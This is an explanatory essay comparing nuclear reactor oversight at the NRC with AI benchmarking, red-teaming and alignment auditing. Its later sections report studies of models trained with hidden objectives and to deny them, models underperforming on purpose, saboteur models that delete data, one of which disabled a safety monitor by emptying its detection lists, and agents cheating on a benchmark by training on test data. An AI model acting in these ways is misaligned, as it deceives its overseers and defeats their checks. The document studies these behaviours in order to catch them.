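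Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 25 years. Each of its two diesel generators fails one time in 20. If both fail, the operators have a 2% chance of not restoring power before the core is damaged. The yearly chance of damage by this route is 1/25 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/50, or 2 in a million.

If bad maintenance disables one generator, the chance rises to 40 in a million a year for as long as the fault lasts. A fault lasting a tenth of a year, about five weeks, adds 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 in a million and is rated white. The same fault found after one week adds about 0.7 in a million and is rated green.

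The result also depends on the operators' chance of failing to restore power, which nobody can measure well. If it is 6% instead of 2%, the five-week fault adds 11.4 in a million and becomes yellow, which moves the plant from column 2 to column 3 of the Action Matrix. The calculation also treats the generators as independent, although the mechanic who damaged one may have serviced both. A risk model makes such assumptions explicit, so an engineer can challenge them more easily than a SALP grade. But a company with good analysts also has a strong incentive to dispute any assumption that affects the colour.

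### The hole in the reactor head

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid, and the boric acid in the water had eaten into the steel. The hole was about four inches by five, and six inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only a quarter of an inch of stainless steel lining remained where there should also have been about 6.5 inches of carbon steel. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

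The plant's performance indicators were green at the time. None of them measured how much metal was left. One tracked leaks of cooling water, but it compared them with the limit in the plant's licence, and this leak was far below that limit.

There were plenty of other signs of corrosion. Boric acid kept fouling the air coolers in the reactor building, and rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. Photographs from the 2000 refuelling shutdown show large deposits of acid on the lid. An NRC inspection team concluded that evidence of corrosion had been present since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to find it.

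*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that NRC inspectors had also known of signs of leaking tubes and corrosion, but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on. The NRC's own review reached a similar conclusion, summarised in its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, that the agency "failed to integrate known or available information" into its assessments of the plant. An inspector who knew about the deposits on the lid might have seen a clogged filter as an urgent warning rather than a nuisance.

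The indicators missed the corrosion, and so did experts who had the relevant evidence. The earliest signs date from the years of SALP.

The risk calculation did not help either. In 2001 the NRC knew that similar plants had cracked tubes and wanted Davis-Besse inspected by the end of the year. It then let the owner wait for a scheduled shutdown in February 2002, after which the plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC allowed the delay partly because of an estimate of the added risk. GAO found that this estimate was flawed and too low, and that it still exceeded the level of risk the agency normally accepted. The finding is a serious criticism of how officials used the model, since a rule that simply followed the estimate would have closed the plant earlier. The NRC replied in a letter to GAO (2004) that the draft report did not give a balanced account of its actions.

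### Safety culture

Davis-Besse drew attention to safety culture, which no indicator measured. Safety culture is the extent to which people in an organisation, from managers to mechanics, put safety ahead of competing aims such as keeping to a schedule. It affects whether someone cleans acid off the reactor lid and asks where it came from, or leaves it because the refuelling is running late. Each decision may look reasonable on its own, and the damage may take years to appear.

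In August 2004 the Commission told its staff to bring safety culture into the oversight process. The staff had inspectors label each finding with its most likely underlying cause, rather than creating a separate score for safety culture. Inspectors chose from a list that eventually had 23 causes. Fourteen concerned human performance, six concerned how the plant found and fixed problems, and three concerned whether employees felt free to raise safety concerns. If the same cause appeared often enough within a year, the NRC declared a "theme", which could lead to closer attention.

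This turned a trained person's impression into a count, but it used many small findings that the Action Matrix ignores. There is some evidence that it worked. A review that the NRC cites found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led towards core damage. These are associations, and inspectors who distrust a plant may record more problems there, but the second result is harder to explain by this bias.

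The labels were less reliable as a description of why mistakes happened. A single mistake may have several causes, and inspectors and operators spent more effort arguing about the label as a plant came closer to the threshold. In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold from four findings to six. Plants then reached it 18 times in about a decade, counting themes based on the broader categories, whereas they would have reached the old threshold 89 times. Some inspectors said the programme had become ineffective because the thresholds were so high.

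### Arguments over more numbers

The best argument for using numbers at the NRC is that they can help it treat operators equally. Inspectors in some regions used to record many more green findings than those in others, and the gap peaked in 2013. Differences between the plants might explain part of the gap, but the NRC also found that inspectors were applying the test for a "minor" problem differently, so some operators were apparently criticized when similar operators in other regions were not. The gap narrowed after the NRC retrained its inspectors in 2015.

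Risk models can also draw attention to dangers that inspectors would neglect out of habit. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) notes that, in plant models, internal fires contribute heavily to the risk of core damage. The staff therefore kept a full fire inspection, though with fewer samples, and proposed deeper cuts elsewhere.

But the indicators now rarely distinguish one plant from another. On average, 86% fewer indicators were white or worse each year in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Plants seem to have improved, because average yearly scrams have roughly halved since the early 2000s and events that could lead towards core damage are down by about 60%. An indicator that is nearly always green may still deter operators from letting standards slip, but it does little to help the NRC decide where to look.

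Another objection is that inspectors will lose initiative. If they can record only problems that pass a screen, they have less reason to pursue something that merely looks odd. The evidence for this is thin, and Davis-Besse shows that inspectors can ignore oddities even when they are free to pursue them. Still, resident inspectors are well placed to notice small oddities. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), one NRC employee says that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems.

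### Inspection since May 2025

In an executive order of 23 May 2025 on reforming the NRC, President Trump directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". Congress had already asked the agency to make its oversight more efficient.

The staff first planned to replace the old indicators with better ones and then cut inspections in the areas the new indicators covered. After industry representatives said that the NRC already had access to enough plant data, the staff soon decided to review the existing indicators case by case instead. It still went ahead with the cuts to inspection. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls this "a missed opportunity". The NRC also proposed ending its separate procedure for checking the figures operators report and moving the important checks into other inspections,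 because inspectors had found few errors that changed a plant's rating.

In January 2026 the commissioners changed the Action Matrix. White results no longer add up to move a plant into column 3, and a white finding no longer counts in the matrix if the operator discovered the problem itself, though the NRC still inspects the repair. This exemption rewards operators for looking for problems, but the staff conceded that it could also hide a decline in performance. The commissioners also reduced the 23 safety-culture labels to the three broad categories.

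In March they approved larger cuts to baseline inspections. The staff had proposed these yearly hours for a typical site:

| Inspection area | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The total falls by 38%. The staff argued that plants had improved much faster than inspection hours had fallen since 2000. Crowell called the comparison somewhat misleading, because the hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling again. Inspections may also be one reason why plants improved. If so, the improvement is a weak reason to cut them.

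The staff judged individual inspections partly by what they had found. Every two years, a team checked how well each plant identified and fixed its own problems. These visits had produced no white findings in ten years, and the staff wanted to abolish them. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, replied that the visits could reveal a weakening safety culture before anything serious happened. The commissioners kept the visits but reduced them to once every three years, with smaller teams.

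Engineering inspections were cut more. They took an average of 280 hours a year, and the staff proposed an annual visit of 175 hours. Crowell and Marzano both wanted to keep the visits annual. The final decision, recorded in the *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum, was to hold one every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Marzano had argued that most engineering findings are green because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing but has not yet failed. The number of serious findings is therefore a poor measure of the visits' value.

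The definition of a minor problem has changed too. Inspectors will now generally record a finding only if the problem had some "actual impact", such as making a safety system unavailable. Operators must still correct minor problems. The new test should reduce disagreements between inspectors, but under it an inspector at Davis-Besse in 2000 who saw only acid on the lid might have struggled to justify a finding. It will also leave fewer green findings, and safety-culture themes are based on those findings. The commissioners have asked the staff to reconsider the threshold for a theme. The staff also recommended fewer hours for inspecting boric acid corrosion, citing surveys and the industry's performance.

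The NRC changed its security inspections in April. It used to run mock attacks on plants to test their guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the operators will lead these drills while the NRC observes.

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program". Each plant will keep two resident inspectors, who will have more freedom to choose what they examine but will also take over some of the visiting specialists' work. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, according to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026). Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that political influence on the regulator put the whole country at risk. She pointed to Japan, where the plant owner's self-inspections had missed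 safety problems before the Fukushima meltdown.

The staff aims to finish reviewing the new programme by December 2028, and the NRC can restore inspections if it sees a significant decline in safety. Crowell wanted the staff to say by the end of 2026 which indicators it would use and what would count as evidence of harm. The Commission's decision requires the review but sets no such criteria.

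## AI benchmark suites and human red-teamers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses both performance indicators and inspectors to judge plants, and AI developers test their models in two similar ways. They run benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a common rule so that different models can be compared. They also employ human red-teamers, who deliberately search for harmful or unwanted behaviour. A suite can show with little effort that a common failure has become less common, but no suite of practical size can rule out a very rare one. There is little evidence so far that suites are displacing red-teamers.

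### From prompts to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key.

A safety benchmark might measure a model's ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The makers collect several hundred prompts, and software sends each one to the model and records the answer. If the questions are multiple-choice, the software compares the answers with a key. If the model answers in its own words, the makers may use a second language model as a judge, with written instructions on what counts as harmful. A formula then combines the results into one figure.

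Suppose a suite has 400 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that merely sound alarming.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 392 of 400 | 380 of 400 |
| Harmless requests answered | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Share of all 500 handled correctly | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of the two success rates | 89.0% | 93.5% |

The models tie if every prompt counts equally, and B scores higher if the two kinds of request count equally. A scores higher if the developer reports only refusals of harmful requests. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission point out in their review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, that people make such decisions when they design the test, which software then runs without them.

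### What a red-teamer does differently

Suppose a pharmacist is testing a chatbot that gives health advice. She asks about a common painkiller and gets a correct answer. But the chatbot didn't ask about other illnesses, as she would have done first, so she drops her planned questions and asks again as a patient who mentions his kidney disease in passing. The chatbot recommends the standard dose. She judges the answer harmful, although every sentence in it would be true for a healthy adult. A software judge that checks answers against a list of forbidden topics would probably have passed it.

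The pharmacist noticed something missing, changed her question because of it and decided for herself what counted as harm. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge. Another pharmacist might have followed a different hunch or thought the error minor. When the developer releases a new version, she will probably ask different questions, so comparing her two reports will not reliably show whether the chatbot has improved.

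### Whether suites are displacing red-teamers

Developers have good reasons to prefer benchmark suites. Software can run a suite on every new version of a model, and repeat runs take little expert time, whereas every red-teaming campaign needs experts. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers regard running a suite as a quick and inexpensive check, though it can be expensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that running HELM, a broad suite from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

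Buyers and journalists can also compare benchmark scores more easily than red-team reports. The European Union's AI Act gives developers another reason to use suites, since it refers to benchmarks as a way of assessing models.

There is good evidence that the use of benchmark suites has spread. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018, 57 of them in 2023. Weidinger and colleagues find that developers, buyers and policymakers use fixed benchmarks to make decisions, including whether to release a model. None of this shows that anyone has cut back on red-teaming. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) describes companies that still employ human testers. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo summarises interviews in which people working on products and policy often thought benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions.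 A count of the hours developers spend on red-teaming each year would show whether they have cut back, but none of these works provides one.

Automated red-teaming may be a more direct alternative to human red-teamers than fixed benchmark suites are. Developers now use language models to search for failures in other language models. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour, so red-teaming itself becomes similar to a benchmark.

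### What a clean result proves

Kaur (2026) calculates how reassuring it is when a model gives no harmful answers to any prompt in a suite. Her paper, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is a preprint from the laboratory of APIsec, a security firm. She does not claim that the mathematics is new, and traces it to a 1983 article in a medical journal.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. If the model poses an elevated risk, it gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of prompts. If its risk is acceptable, the share is smaller, at *rp*, where *r* is a number between 0 and 1. When *r* is 0.5, for example, the acceptable model fails half as often. Assuming that the prompts are independent, the chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n* for the riskier model and (1 − *rp*)^*n* for the acceptable one. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

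[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*

The evaluator chooses a standard, *τ*, which is the factor by which she wants to multiply those odds. A *τ* of 0.5 means that a clean result must at least halve them. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the number of prompts she needs is

*n* ≈ −ln *τ* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

With a harm rate of 1%, and *r* and *τ* both at 0.5, the exact answer is 138 prompts. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 25% chance of getting through all 138 without a failure, and a model that fails on 0.5% has about a 50% chance. An evaluator who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now see a one-in-three chance that the risk is elevated. That is useful but far from proof of safety. The number of prompts rises quickly as the harm becomes rarer or the standard stricter:

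| Effect on the odds of elevated risk | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run. Even at that size, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, so the suite cannot certify that such harms are absent, even to a fairly lax standard. Existing suites are far smaller. The largest of the eight she examined has 2,100 prompts, and the widely cited AdvBench has 520. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

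The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds that the model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, *τ* should be 0.01. The regulator would then need 915 prompts to test for a harm rate of 1%, which is practical, and about 92,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is barely within the ceiling. Counting borderline answers as harmful would reduce the number of prompts needed because the recorded harm rate would be higher, but the suite would then measure a broader kind of failure.

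Real suites usually provide less evidence than the formula implies, because their prompts are not independent. Many are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction would reduce them to the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that the prompts differ from what users ask, or that the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

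A harmful answer can be more informative than a clean result because it proves that the model can give one. If the pharmacist repeats her question and gets the dangerous dose again, no number of harmless answers to other questions can refute her. But a single failure is weak evidence about how often the model fails. If the higher of Kaur's two rates were 1%, one harmful answer in 520 would favour the lower rate, since a model that fails 1% of the time should give about five.

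### One campaign against 4,400 prompts

Kaur applies the same reasoning to red-teaming. Suppose a skilled tester has a 90% chance of finding the harm if the model poses an elevated risk, and a 10% chance if its risk is acceptable. If the tester finds nothing, the odds of elevated risk fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). If a model with elevated risk produces the harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, a suite would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence.

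This comparison is only an illustration, because Kaur chose the 90% and 10% herself. To measure the first figure, a developer would have to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability and record how often the testers find it. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The second figure is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

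When a tester sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, the campaign counts as a single trial because the prompts are not independent tests. A second trial requires someone else to start again without seeing the first tester's notes.

The same calculation shows why an attack success rate proves little by itself. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 85% of the time against acceptable ones, a failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by only a third. If it succeeds equally often against both, the result is no evidence of which kind of model was tested. A high success rate may mean that the testers are good at finding danger, or that their definition of harm is so broad that every model fails.

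### What the benchmarks measure

Kaur's calculation assumes that the suite measures the right thing. Bean and colleagues examined whether benchmarks for language models do. They searched 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

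Convenient material can distort a test in ways its makers do not notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

The review relied on expert judgement. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than they look, but the reviewers would have to be badly mistaken for the finding about statistical tests to be wrong.

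Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. But accuracy scores on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked the models in an order closer to that of the reasoning benchmarks than to that of the other bias benchmarks.

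One item in the bias benchmark BBQ states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. A developer could therefore improve a model's bias score by making it better at reading. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

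They also found that the scoring method affected the rankings. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, and sharing this method predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. These suites may partly measure how well a model's style suits the judge.

Score names can also mislead. In Solanke's catalogue, one benchmark's "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, while another's is a weighted score for medical safety. Of the 195 benchmarks, 165 are only in English, so their scores may be poor evidence of how a model behaves in another language, such as Swahili. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 as stale, so faulty questions that users find may go unfixed.

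### Faulty questions and solved tests

Even prominent suites contain serious errors. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software and checks their solutions with automatic tests. The research organisation Epoch AI rates it as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the suite, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The error rate in the rest of the suite is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

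FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also needed correcting. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Wrong answer keys do the most damage on hard questions, because few people can spot the mistake.

By then the problems were also close to losing their value as a test. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on the hardest tier was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6% on the corrected set. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated benchmark no longer separates the best models, because they all score close to the maximum. Koyejo cites a 2026 study which found that nearly half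 of widely used benchmarks were saturated.

Models can also score well because they have already seen the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, correctly filled in hidden answer options from MMLU, a popular knowledge test, 57% of the time. That rate is far above chance, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. Software agents have also cheated on PostTrainBench, where the task is to improve another model. Some trained the model on the test data or downloaded a version that someone else had already improved.

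Replacing old questions can introduce new biases. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two models can each solve a different half of a large pool of questions. If the organisers remove every question that the first model solves, the first will score zero and the second will look much better, although the two are equally able. Wohnig and colleagues propose running benchmarks more like school exams, with questions that organisers keep secret, replace regularly and publish only after retiring them.

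People who check benchmarks can also make mistakes. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) changed the wording of questions in five safety benchmarks to see whether two models' scores moved when they should. Sometimes the scoring program never read the changed wording, so the scores stayed the same and the benchmark looked stable. The researchers introduced another error while fixing an earlier one, and found it only by inspecting the detailed output. The study is small and covers the researchers' own mistakes, but nobody could have spotted these mistakes from the final scores.

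### Who writes the hard questions

In the working paper *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that benchmarks depend on the kind of expert judgement they seem to replace. As models improve, they all answer the easy questions correctly, and only a shrinking number of hard ones distinguish them. Suppose two models both solve 90 of a suite's 100 questions. Of the remaining ten, one solves six and the other three, so they score 96% and 93%. The whole difference comes from those ten questions, and if the answer key is wrong for three of them, the ranking may be wrong too.

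In their model, the power of a question to separate the best systems is

*φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the leading models. The function *φ* is greatest when the two are equal, because a question that every model solves, or that every model fails, can't show which model is better. The last term, *z*, is the question's exposure, from 0 to 1, which rises as developers train on it or on similar questions. A fixed suite therefore loses value as either *c* or *z* rises. To keep it useful, its makers must keep adding questions near the limit of what models can do, and Esposito and Zhang expect only a few experts to be able to write them.

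They support this with data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a company in the market for such expertise, and report that people whose judgement is hard to reduce to rules command higher pay. The company has an interest in the conclusion that expert labour is scarce and valuable. Higher pay also does not establish their model's assumption that the cost of good questions will rise faster and faster as AI improves. Some hard tasks, such as making a program run faster, are easy to check by machine and may not need many experts to set. But the wrong answers in FrontierMath make the basic argument plausible, at least in fields where few people can check the work.

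Esposito and Zhang also argue that the market will supply too few good questions. A company that pays for a better benchmark bears the whole cost, while its rivals, customers and regulators share the benefit. They recommend public funding. They would keep the questions secret, because publishing them would soon make them useless, but make the rules for choosing and scoring them public.

### People against software

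Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated red-teaming. Their employer, the security firm Dreadnode, runs a website where people try to defeat the protections of language models. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved automation. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, successful manual users were about five times as fast as those who used automation.

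The gap does not show that automation would help everyone by the same amount. People chose their own methods, and those able to write an automated attack were probably already more skilled. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation, and treated a very large number of requests as a sign of it, so the automated group contained many people who had simply tried more often. More than half of the automated cases also included manual work.

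The challenges had clear answers, and the website could verify when a user had succeeded. The pharmacist had no similar way to check whether the advice was harmful. The study is good evidence that software helps to search for a known kind of failure, but it provides much less evidence about recognising a new one.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human testers vary widely in skill, so their average performance may be a poor guide to what the best can do, and that software can make far more attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* reports that human testers and software each find failures the other tends to miss.

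### Ranking models and certifying them

Koyejo defends benchmarks by distinguishing two uses of a score. A developer may use it to find out which of two models is better, or a regulator may use it to certify that a model is good enough. Koyejo argues that a benchmark can be reliable for the first use but not the second, because it can rank models correctly even when its scores are misleading about how good each model is.

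The best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard benchmark, and models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. The original scores were therefore higher than the models could achieve on new pictures. But the models that ranked highest on the original test still ranked highest on the new one, so researchers who had used the original to choose between models had mostly chosen well. Koyejo warns that the rankings may not hold if some developers train for the test much more than others do.

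The defence is weaker for safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, usually ranked models in a similar order, but benchmarks of the same safety property often did not, especially for bias and for refusing harmful requests. They caution that safety may have several parts, so two good benchmarks could disagree because they measure different ones. Even so, a developer whose model ranks first on one test of refusal cannot assume it would rank first on another.

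Ranking models can also require more data than certifying them. According to Kaur, if one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a suite the size of AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require nearly 3,700 prompts per model. When failures are rare, a small lead in a safety ranking may be mostly luck, and most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed lack statistical tests, which makes such leads hard to interpret.

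Red-teaming does not solve this problem, because its results are even harder to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer. In Dreadnode's data, only 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. If one red team reported success per attempt and another reported success per challenge, the same model could look very safe in one report and very unsafe in the other.

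A developer who trusts a bad ranking may waste a few weeks on the wrong version of a model, but if a regulator trusts a bad certificate, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. A company can try a product on a small group of users first, but Koyejo notes that a regulator often has to decide before anyone has used it. Certificates exist in fields such as aviation and medical devices, but in his view nobody yet knows how to produce a general one for AI systems that people can use for almost anything.

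## AI auditors: investigation by people and by software

An AI audit is an investigation of an AI system or its developer that ends in a stated finding on safety or compliance. An auditor of an AI model, like a red-teamer, chooses each question based on the last answer. Since 2025, developers have built software that does much of this work, and researchers have begun to test auditors by giving them models with planted faults. So far, people working with software have done better than software alone, though the trials with people are very small.

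### From a suspicion to a finding

Suppose a model only praises research by employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but gives everyone else frank feedback. An auditor who doesn't know this chats with the model for an hour and notices nothing odd. She then tries a less common tool, which makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Several of the imaginary users mention that they work at Anthropic. This anomaly leads her to hypothesise that the model treats Anthropic employees differently. She submits the same weak research plan twice, and the model praises it when she claims to be an Anthropic researcher but criticises it when she claims to work for a rival. She then has to decide whether to write up the finding or keep looking for something worse.

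*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a software auditor that found such a fault in a similar way. A fixed test would have caught the favouritism only if its designers had thought to check for it.

### The auditing game

The best-known test of human auditors is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training tried to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring a recipe higher if it contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes, and it also began to exploit others that it knew only from the documents. Further training taught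 it not to admit the objective.

Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

Access is the obvious explanation, but only one team failed, so skill or luck could also account for the difference. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. A second game somewhat supports the access explanation. Jordan Taylor and colleagues had auditors look for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that exchanging messages was again not enough to identify these models.

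Such games give auditors the feedback they need to develop trustworthy intuition, whereas an auditor who clears a real model may never learn what she missed. But a team cannot replay a game once it knows the answer, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes it as nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

### Anthropic's software auditors

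In July 2025 Anthropic announced three auditing agents, language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. The first, an investigator, played Marks's game. It could chat with the model, search the training data and use tools to read the model's internal activity, and it won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%.

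Running extra copies helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. If ten copies each had an independent 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one would find it about 75% of the time, but the right answer might be only one of the ten given. The 42% figure may also overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the investigator and to test it.

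The second agent built tests for behaviours that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third held hundreds of conversations, looking for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

That October, Anthropic released a tool for other researchers, described in *Petri* (2025). A researcher writes a "seed instruction" sketching a situation, such as a hospital whose managers secretly monitor a clinical assistant's advice for cost. An auditor agent plays the other people involved and simulates the files and tools. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Another language model, the judge, then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. A related tool, Bloom, generates tests for a behaviour that a researcher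 describes.

People still decide what to look for, because Anthropic found that models were not very good at inventing detailed strategies from scratch. People also follow up unexpected results. Researchers who read Petri's transcripts noticed models trying to expose wrongdoing by their fictional employers. In further trials, some models did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was the harmless act of putting sugar in sweets.

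Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions or stopped after one refusal, and some of its judge models showed slight signs of favouring models from their own family. Anthropic advises using the scores to compare models rather than as absolute measures, because they depend on the mix of situations tested.

### Three saboteurs among five models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested auditing by a person and software together. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. The software, Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, which someone guessing at random would do about 3% of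 the time.

The software's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The software had flagged most of the incriminating transcripts individually, but averaging hid their high scores. If ten of a model's 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, which a harmless but erratic model could easily exceed. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a model "fixed" a crashing safety monitor by emptying the monitor's lists of things to detect.

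None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the trial is only weak evidence about models that have. The software would also have succeeded without human help if the comparison had been with the ordinary Claude model, which misbehaves much less than the two benign versions did.

### Scoring the auditors

Solanke observes that people often assume an audit is good instead of testing it. AuditBench tests audit quality on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models, with four models for each behaviour. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

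An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
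| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Honesty steering changes the model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers.

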